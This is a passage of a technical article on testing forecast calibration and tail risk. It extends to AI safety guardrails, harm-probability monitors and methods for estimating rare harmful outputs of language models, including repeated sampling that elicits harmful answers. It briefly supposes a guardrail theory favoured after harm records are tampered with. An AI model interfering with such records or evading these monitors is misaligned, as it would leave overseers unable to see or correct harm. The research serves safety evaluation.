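Coverage that is too high at the low levels and too low at the high ones is a sign of heavy tails. If the intervals were just too narrow, coverage would fall short at every level. Checking the 50% level also takes far fewer cases. About 175 are enough to tell 60.6% coverage from 50% with 80% power, while detecting the same problem at the 95% level would take more than six million. But the test still doesn't measure how far outcomes fall outside the widest interval.

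A tester can count misses above and below the interval separately without new forecasts. If 5% of outcomes exceed the upper bound of a central 95% interval, twice the intended 2.5%, the tester needs about 380 cases to detect the excess with 80% power. Basic conformal prediction and some other methods guarantee only the total miss rate, so misses can be split unevenly between the two sides without violating the guarantee.

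### Every level at once

When a system gives a full probability distribution, the probability integral transform (PIT) tests all the levels together. The PIT of an outcome is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the hospital model's forecasts were normal distributions, its day 1 interval of 112–156 would imply a centre of 134 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so that day's 131 arrivals would have a PIT of 0.39. The 187 arrivals on day 13 would have a PIT of 0.999.

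If the forecasts are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% quantile, another 10% fall between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. This holds however much the forecasts vary from day to day. A histogram of the PIT values should therefore be flat. Different faults give it different shapes, as these calculations for normal forecasts show:

| Fault | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth |
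|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Stated standard deviation half the true one | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Stated standard deviation twice the true one | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Forecast centred one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% |
| Student t errors, correct standard deviation | 7% | 26% | 7% |

The last row could easily mislead a developer into narrowing the forecasts, because it looks like mild underconfidence. Narrowing them would make the extreme misses even larger relative to the stated uncertainty. The heavy tails appear only in much finer bins. About 0.6% of outcomes have a PIT above 0.999, six times as many as there should be. Even then, the PIT hardly changes with how far out an outcome falls. If 400 patients had arrived on day 13, the PIT would have been almost exactly 1, in the same bin as for 187.

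Errors that cancel out can also produce a flat histogram. The unfocused forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues has a perfectly flat histogram, although its forecasts are always half a unit too high or too low. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) likewise warn in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that the PIT is an aggregate check that doesn't establish whether individual forecasts are calibrated. They study AI models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which predict one column of a data table from the others and output a whole distribution. The PIT would be easy to calculate for these models, but the main benchmarks mostly measure the errors of single-number predictions.

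### A score that counts distance

The interval score, used earlier to compare the models of London homes, does take account of distance. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) gives the formula:

$$\text{IS} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. An interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if the outcome is anywhere inside it. An outcome of 21 is one unit outside and scores 10 + 40 = 50. An outcome of 25 is five units outside and scores 10 + 200 = 210. The penalty per unit rises with the coverage level and is 200 for a 99% interval.

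The factor 2/α makes it best for forecasters to state their real quantiles. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper bound by a small amount d. The width always grows by d, but whenever the outcome lies above the bound, the penalty falls by (2/α)d. The expected change is

$$d\left[1 - \frac{2}{\alpha}P(Y>u)\right]$$

Raising the upper bound u of a 95% interval improves the expected score if more than 2.5% of the probability lies above u, and lowering it improves the score if less than 2.5% does. The best upper bound is therefore the 97.5% quantile, and by the same argument the best lower bound is the 2.5% quantile. Statisticians call a score proper if reporting the true distribution, or the true quantiles, gives the best expected result.

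The interval score fixes the problem in the earlier insurance example, where the shorter of two 95% intervals missed only the most expensive claims. The interval from £1,013 to £6,325 has an expected score of £11,643. The shorter one, from £1,000 to £4,472, has a worse expected score of £12,416.

The penalty has no upper limit, so a few extreme misses can dominate the average. Take 100 intervals that are each 10 units wide, with five misses of one unit each. The average score is 12. If one of the five misses is 100 units, the average rises to 51.6, and that case accounts for 78% of it. This sensitivity to extreme misses is appropriate if harm is proportional to the size of the miss, but it makes the average noisy. In the Student t example, the expected score is 5.65 standard deviations, compared with 4.68 if the errors were normal. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the average is about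 0.41 for the t errors and 0.14 for the normal ones.

The score is mainly useful for comparing forecasters on the same cases, because its size depends on the units and on how hard the questions are. Testers can also combine interval scores at several levels. With very many levels, the combination approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Renda and colleagues used to grade language models. The CRPS applies the Brier score to the question "will the outcome be at most z?" and adds up the results for every z:

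$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}(y\le z)\big)^2\,dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than z.

### Why not judge forecasts on the disasters alone?

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards people who always predict extremes.

In their simulation, each day's conditions μ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and gives the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run record. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it. Lower scores are better:

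| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all days | CRPS, all days | Mean squared error, highest 5% | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.12 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 0.57 | 4.30 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 2.05 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on extreme days, despite being by far the worst over all days. On days when the outcome was 2, the perfect forecasts were centred on 0.67 on average, because an outcome that high usually takes luck as well as favourable conditions. The extremist's forecasts were centred on 3.17, which is closer to 2. When conditions determine the outcome almost completely, the perfect forecaster is the best on extreme days too. The problem is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and financial crises.

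After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted. Whatever the merits of that case, judging forecasters only after a disaster gives them a reason to warn of one every time.

Scoring only the extreme days means multiplying a proper score by 1 when the outcome passes the threshold and by 0 otherwise. Lerch and colleagues explain that the multiplied score is no longer proper. The forecast with the best expected score is the true distribution with everything below the threshold removed. A forecaster who believes there is a 1% chance of a flood would therefore get a better expected score by announcing that a flood is certain.

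The same thing happened with real forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all 106 quarters, a model whose volatility could change over time had a CRPS of 0.292 for the current quarter, compared with 0.330 for a simpler model with constant volatility. In roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored better, narrowly for the current quarter and by more for forecasts a year ahead (0.870 compared with 0.970). In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models in the study implausibly seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

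*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) notes that calibration checks have the same problem. Even perfect intervals cover too few of the extreme outcomes, for the reason given earlier about heat records. Grouping cases by forecast probability, as in the earlier test for yes-or-no events, avoids this.

### Weighted scores

Weighted scores put more emphasis on extremes without dropping the ordinary days. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold r:

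$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_{r}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}(y\le z)\big)^2\,dz$$

Every day still counts toward the score. When the outcome is below r, as on an ordinary day, the score penalizes any probability the forecaster placed above r, so someone who always predicts disaster is penalized nearly every day. In the simulation, with r set at the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. In the American growth data, the model with changing volatility again scored better for the current quarter, at 0.052 against 0.062.

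Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to score single-number forecasts with an emphasis on extreme events. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided suitable scores.

Weighted scores have limits of their own. In the simulation, the unconditional forecaster scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect one. More seriously, the score can favour the wrong forecast when the threshold is so high that no outcome passes it. It then reduces to

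$$\int_r^\infty \big(1-F(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

which is smallest for the forecast with the lightest tail. A forecast that gives no probability at all to a disaster gets a perfect zero until the disaster happens. Lerch and colleagues saw this in simulated samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores stopped favouring the mixture, and statistical tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly preferred the normal forecast. Even at moderate thresholds, weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

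### No score can guarantee the right tail

Collecting more data does not fully solve this. Brehmer and Strokorb's *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. The theorem requires only that expected scores are finite and that some allowed forecast has a heavier tail than the true distribution.

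The idea is to mix a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Call the true distribution G, the heavy-tailed one H and the share λ. The forecast is λH + (1 − λ)G. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B, with lower scores better. The proof has three steps:

1. If outcomes followed the mixture, the mixture would be the best forecast, so its expected score there is no worse than G's.
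2. That expected score is an average over outcomes from H, with weight λ, and outcomes from G, with weight 1 − λ. The mixture can do better than G on the H part, but H itself is the best possible forecast there. The mixture's advantage on that part is therefore at most S(G, H) − S(H, H).
3. The mixture's disadvantage on the G part, multiplied by 1 − λ, can't exceed its advantage on the H part multiplied by λ. Hence

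$$S(\text{mixture}, G) - S(G,G) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[S(G,H)-S(H,H)\big]$$

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the gap approaches zero as λ approaches zero. The tail is still wrong for every λ above zero, because far enough out nearly all the mixture's probability comes from H.

For example, suppose the true distribution is a standard normal, and the forecast mixes into it one part in a million of a Pareto distribution whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x². The forecast probability of an outcome above 10 is then about 1 in 100 million, which is about 10¹⁵ times the true probability. Yet the forecast's expected CRPS exceeds the true distribution's 0.56 by less than 10⁻¹².

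The CRPS gap is the same if the forecast and the true distribution swap roles. In that more dangerous case, the forecast leaves out a rare source of enormous outcomes, and the average score barely changes. The logarithmic score depends on the probability density at the outcome, so it can penalize the omission much more strongly, but only once such an outcome is in the data.

Allen and colleagues show that the theorem's limitation remains even when several proper scores are used together. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that one can still score less extreme features of the tail, such as a high quantile, or expected shortfall when paired with VaR. The theorem concerns how the tail behaves in the limit, which no finite record reaches.

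### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, the paper by Allen and colleagues, takes a different approach. Instead of reducing everything to one score, it asks two questions about outcomes above a high threshold t. The first is whether they occur as often as forecast. To answer it, a tester divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t:

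$$\text{occurrence ratio} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(y_i>t)}{\sum_i \big(1-F_i(t)\big)}$$

If the forecasts give 1,000 days an average 0.8% chance of more than 180 arrivals, they predict eight such days. If twelve occur, the ratio of observed to predicted days is 1.5, which suggests the forecasts understated the risk, though with so few days the difference could be luck.

The second question is whether the outcomes that pass the threshold go as far beyond it as forecast. For each one, the tester calculates a PIT using only the part of the forecast above t:

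$$z = \frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For day 13 at the hospital, with t at the upper bound of 173, z is 0.96. According to the forecast, only 4% of days with more than 173 arrivals should have more than 187. One such value proves little, but if most of them are close to 1, the forecast tail is too light. Although this test uses only the extreme days, it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it compares each outcome with what the forecast implied for outcomes above t, so perfect forecasts still pass.

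A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice, a tester has to choose a threshold low enough to leave some data above it.

Neither condition is enough alone. A forecast that doubles the probability of every outcome above t keeps the right shape there, so it passes the severity test, but it predicts extremes twice as often as they occur. For the opposite failure, Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed forecaster". Each day has its own value of Δ, which determines how quickly large outcomes become unlikely:

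$$P(Y>x) = e^{-\Delta x}$$

The values come from a gamma distribution with mean 1. The forecaster uses the same formula but draws Δ independently from the same distribution, so each forecast is for the wrong day.

Suppose the outcomes are storm losses in millions of pounds and Δ has a variance of 1/4. Averaged over days, the true and forecast probabilities of a loss above t are both

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{4}\right)^{-4}$$

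For a threshold of £10 million, that is about 1 in 150, and the occurrence ratio is exactly right in the long run. But losses that large happen mostly on days when Δ is small, and the forecaster doesn't know which days those are. Losses above £10 million exceed the threshold by £4.67 million on average, while the forecasts imply £1.33 million. At a threshold of £20 million, the actual average excess is six times the forecast one. As the threshold rises, the z values concentrate at 1 and the severity condition fails completely.

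A flat PIT histogram does not guarantee tail calibration either. For example, when μ is fixed at 0 so that outcomes are standard normal, the unfocused forecaster on average assigns outcomes above 3 about 4.7 times their true probability.

A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day can pass tests of both average coverage and tail calibration without knowing which days are dangerous. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest grouping cases by the information available beforehand, then repeating the tests in each group.

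The tests also need a lot of data. With 100 outcomes above the threshold, the occurrence ratio has a margin of error of about ±20%. If the threshold is the 99.5th percentile, getting 100 such outcomes takes about 20,000 cases.

### Rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues had enough rainfall data to try this, with 81,548 pairs of one-day-ahead forecasts and measurements from 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018. Their thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past measurements.

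The raw forecasts were the 51 runs of the European weather centre's ensemble. They were biased and too narrow, and they gave zero probability to any amount above the highest run. Smoothing the runs into a continuous distribution improved the tail but seemed to worsen overall calibration. The researchers also corrected the ensemble statistically, once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which allows for heavier tails.

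The two corrected versions were hard to tell apart by the usual measures. Both were far more reliable overall than the raw ensemble, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the other's. A developer choosing by CRPS would have picked the logistic version, even though its tail was much too light.

The researchers tested each condition separately. For the logistic version and both uncorrected ones, the p-values at 10 and 15 millimetres were zero to numerical precision on both tests. (A p-value is the probability of a deviation at least this large if the forecasts were correct.) The GEV version did much better:

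| Threshold | p-value, occurrence | p-value, severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Allen and colleagues describe the GEV forecasts as tail calibrated, but at every threshold one of the two p-values is below 0.05. With so much data, the tests can detect deviations too small to matter. The tests also treat the pairs as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the true p-values are probably higher. The GEV tail was clearly much better than the logistic one, but the tests do not show that it was calibrated.

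### Training a model to get the tail right

If errors in the tail barely change the usual scores, a model trained on those scores is likely to learn little about the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, examined this with three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They defined an extreme as a wind above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile.

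The researchers trained one kind of neural network 100 times on the CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and similar, almost flat PIT histograms, but their tails ranged from reasonably well calibrated above the threshold to badly wrong. A developer who checked only the CRPS and the PIT histogram would get a good or bad tail by chance.

The researchers then added one of two penalties to the training score. One was for tail miscalibration, measured from the two conditions above, and the other was the threshold-weighted CRPS. They tried both on three kinds of model. The simplest uses a linear formula to set the centre and spread of a roughly normal distribution. The second uses a neural network for the same job. The third is a generative model that produces samples and assumes no particular shape. The table gives the change on new data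 compared with training on the CRPS alone, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Model | Penalty added | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
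| Generative | Tail miscalibration | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The linear model's overall calibration error rose 187% from a small starting value, and in absolute terms its tail improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Still, the weighted CRPS seems the better choice. It improved the tail by 45% to 49% on all three models with little downside, while the direct penalty hardly helped the neural network on average. The penalty helped most where the original tail was worst, and it could slightly harm a tail that was already good.

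The trade-off arises because none of these models can represent the true distribution exactly. A model that learned the true distribution would be calibrated both overall and in the tail. Changing the training score can also have less predictable effects. When Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN and TabICL on different scores, training on a given score did not always give the best results on that score.

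Wessel and his co-authors say they would have preferred higher thresholds but lacked the data. About one measurement in 40 exceeds 12.5 metres per second, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models forecast the most damaging storms.

### Choosing a test

The sample sizes below assume independent cases and, where they refer to detecting a fault, 80% power.

| Test | Failure detected | Failure missed | Data needed |
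|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at several levels | Intervals too narrow or wide; wrong shape of errors | Size of misses beyond the widest interval | About 175 cases for the Student t example at the 50% level; about 980 for a doubled miss rate at 99% |
| Misses on each side | Lopsided intervals | Size of misses | About 380 cases for a doubled miss rate on one side of a 95% interval |
| PIT histogram | Bias; wrong spread; wrong shape near the centre | Errors that cancel out; distance of extreme outcomes | About 300 cases for the Student t example with ten bins |
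| Interval score | Large misses; lopsided bounds; needless width | Which of these faults caused a bad score; rare sources of extreme outcomes | Often thousands of cases if errors are heavy-tailed |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Worse forecasts than a rival's above a threshold | Faults below the threshold; a tail that is too light, if no outcome has passed the threshold | Enough cases for many outcomes to pass the threshold |
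| Occurrence ratio | Extremes more or less frequent than forecast | Extremes much larger than forecast | About 100 outcomes above the threshold for a margin of 20% |
| Severity test | Extremes larger or smaller than forecast | Wrong frequency of extremes | About 100 outcomes above the threshold to detect large errors |

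## What can such a check say about an AI system's estimate of a rare harm?

An AI system may have to judge how likely an action is to cause harm, as well as how large some quantity will be. A statement such as "There is a 5% chance that this software update will delay someone's treatment" has no interval to check, so a tester has to group similar statements and compare the stated probability with how often the event happened, as in the earlier example of events rated at 70%.

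This works well for moderate probabilities. Testing a stated 5% is like counting the misses of 95% intervals. If a system correctly rates 1,000 actions at 20%, between about 175 and 225 of them will usually cause harm. At one in a million, the most likely number is zero, but it would also be zero for much higher risks. The table shows the chance of a record with no harm at all:

| True risk per action | 1,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
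|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |

A system that understates the risk a hundredfold therefore has a 90% chance of a clean record over 1,000 actions.

Counting harms can refute an estimated risk of one in a million much more easily than support it. A single harm in 1,000 actions would be strong evidence against the estimate, because that would happen only 0.1% of the time if the estimate were correct. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million actions without harm. Detecting a tenfold understatement of the risk with 80% power takes about 300,000 actions, and detecting a twofold one takes about 10 million.

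### Why a good record at 5% does not carry over

Suppose a system has an excellent record at 5% and 20%, and now puts the risk of an action at one in a million. Suppose also that its reasoning about such risks contains a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases, and that the true risk is then 1%. The overall risk is

$$0.999 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011$$

Suppose an AI system puts the chance of a harm at one in a million, but in one case in 1,000 it has made a mistake and the true chance is one percentage point higher. The average chance of harm is then 11 in a million, which is 11 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same mistakes would hardly affect the record at 5%, because they would raise the average only from 5% to 5.001%.

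Broad groups can also hide the error. If a tester groups all forecasts below 1% together, those near 1% will account for almost all the events. The error also has little effect on scores, as with errors in the tail. Estimating one in a million when the true probability is one in 1,000 worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.000001.

Some safety tools now use stated probabilities of harm. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the early part of a language model's output and estimates the probability that the rest will be unsafe. Its training targets come from repeated sampling. If a developer sampled 100 continuations for each target, the smallest target above zero would be 1%, and a risk of one in 1,000 would usually get a target of zero, as would a risk of one in a million.

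*CORA* (2026) applies a conformal method to agents that operate mobile phones. It gives each proposed action a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, it counts the harmful actions that would have passed in n calibration cases and requires

$$\frac{\text{harmful actions passed} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

As with conformal intervals, stricter limits need more calibration cases. A limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 cases, even if none of the actions is harmful. The limit is also a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of the actions it carries out to be harmful.

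### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical study of a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm could be too high. The guardrail has several theories of the world to work with. One is right, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail averages the theories' estimates of harm, the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. If it always uses the highest estimate, it may block every action. The paper proposes using the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

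The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the running total down to and including that theory. Its bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives. Here is an invented example:

| Theory | Current probability | Harm it predicts | Kept at α = 0.1 | Kept at α = 0.05 |
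|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8% | 60% | No | Yes |
| D | 2% | 90% | No | No |

The bound is 5% when α is 0.1 and 60% when α is 0.05. The ordinary weighted average is 8.7%, so the supposedly cautious bound is lower than the average when α is 0.1.

The guarantee depends on α being small enough. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the accepted chance that the bound ever fails. If α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. The proof has two steps:

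1. Evidence seldom turns strongly against the truth. Betting against the true theory can't make money on average, so the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20 this way is at most 1 in 20. It follows that the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its prior. The same argument works for any δ.
2. Otherwise, the true theory's probability stays above α. The running total can't exceed 1, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and the bound is at least as high as the harm that theory predicts.

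The result holds even if the data don't come from stable conditions, so it is stronger than most of the guarantees discussed so far. But the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, and choosing α requires some idea of how large that prior is, which nobody has for a description of the real world.

The guarantee is also hard to use for very small risks. If δ is 5%, a stated bound of one in a million has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To support an overall risk of one in a million, δ has to be about that small too. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α would then have to be below one in a billion.

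Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game with 1,024 possible reward rules. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, as the theorem requires, but rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the ordinary average.

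A second result resembles the earlier failures of conditional coverage. For large α, the bound was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, because it did well on less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low.

The data on harm can also be misleading. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well until the recording fails. After that, the second theory fits better, even though the first describes what people care about. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating interference with the records as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail is meant to prevent even the first instance of it.

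### What the later versions say about calibration

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the guardrail into a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. The paper acknowledges that if the system gives a scenario a probability of effectively zero, the probability of harm given that scenario is undefined. It suggests that the guardrail could refuse questions whose premise is too improbable.

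According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's training aims to make its predictor well calibrated about whether statements are true. The fullest theoretical treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), defines a failure of caution as the predictor being confident when an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data and prior would not be. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, the predictor fails if it gives a probability below 5% when the ideal reasoner's is above 10%. A predictor that gave a probability of one in a million when the ideal was 9% would not count as failing.

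A smaller tolerance would catch that error, and the paper proves that failures become vanishingly rare at any small tolerance as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the ideal ones for nearly all the questions it will be given. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, and it doesn't establish how much training a tolerance of one in a million would need. The paper also notes that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions.

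Even perfect agreement with the ideal reasoner wouldn't guarantee calibration against the world, because the data may not reveal a hazard. The paper's safety theorem addresses the danger that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. It does not cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power. The paper gives requirements for a system that developers have not fully built, and recommends testing the assumptions on any real version.

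### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Small probabilities of harm matter because AI systems are used at such a large scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest estimate, the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. A billion queries at a failure rate of one in a million would give 1,000 failures. This estimate requires knowing the failure rate, which depends on what counts as a failure.

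*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem on three very small language models. It estimated the probability that a random input would make a certain token the model's top choice. The models were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs per setting, so the researchers could measure true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs. At one in a billion, even the "true" value is based on about four occurrences, so its standard error is nearly 50% of the estimate.

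The most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Write p(x) for the original probability of a sample x and q(x) for its probability under the altered process. With k samples, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}(x_i\text{ is a failure})$$

For example, if the change makes a failure 10,000 times as likely, each failure counts as 1/10,000. Ten failures in 1,000 samples then give an estimate of one in a million.

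Importance sampling still has to find some failures, so Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need any. It records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. The method did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling.

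That ranking partly reflects how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score could not handle estimates of exactly zero, which some methods produced, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer facing an unknown risk would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark with a score that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events, while the pairing method tended to overestimate them.

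Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples advance at each stage, six stages give a probability of one in a million. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the pairing method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the pairing method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Wu and Hilton's original score gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

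In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results. This matched simple sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that one answer per question reveals little about the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

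Those 10,000 attempts were also the standard for checking the estimates, so the check provides little evidence about risks much below one in 10,000. Some estimates were far lower. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. Even if the first estimate is right, it applies to one exact wording and is almost no guide to the risk from people who ask the same thing differently.

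Errors by the judge that labels answers as harmful also limit how accurate the estimate can be. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a model with a true harm rate of one in a million will appear to have a rate about 100 times as high. Collecting more samples will not reveal a kind of harm that the judge misses.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and gives more of the sampling effort to partly written answers that seem to be moving towards the rare event. New methods are appearing quickly, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at a very early stage.

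### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A developer also needs to know what will happen on queries that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the most dangerous queries in a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

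$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The exponent would be about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 60. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000. A tenfold difference in one measurement therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about 50. Using ten points reduces this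 sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method.

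The 72% is itself a kind of hit rate, so it doesn't show how large the misses were. If the 72% and the average error were calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

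The extrapolation assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The experiments satisfied the first assumption by design, but attackers who learn from their failures would violate it. The experiments checked the second over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but their results do not establish it.

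Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own risk estimates, fitting it on 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and testing it on the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals. If the researchers split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every original had rewordings in both the fitting and test sets. In that case, the test shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests.

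*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the agent itself easier to forecast. Its method splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting and a large set that stands in for deployment, then trains the agent so that its worst case in the large set can be predicted from the small one. The paper also warns that importance sampling and staged methods involve causing many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous when an agent's failures are severe.

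### Does skill at probabilities transfer to extreme risks?

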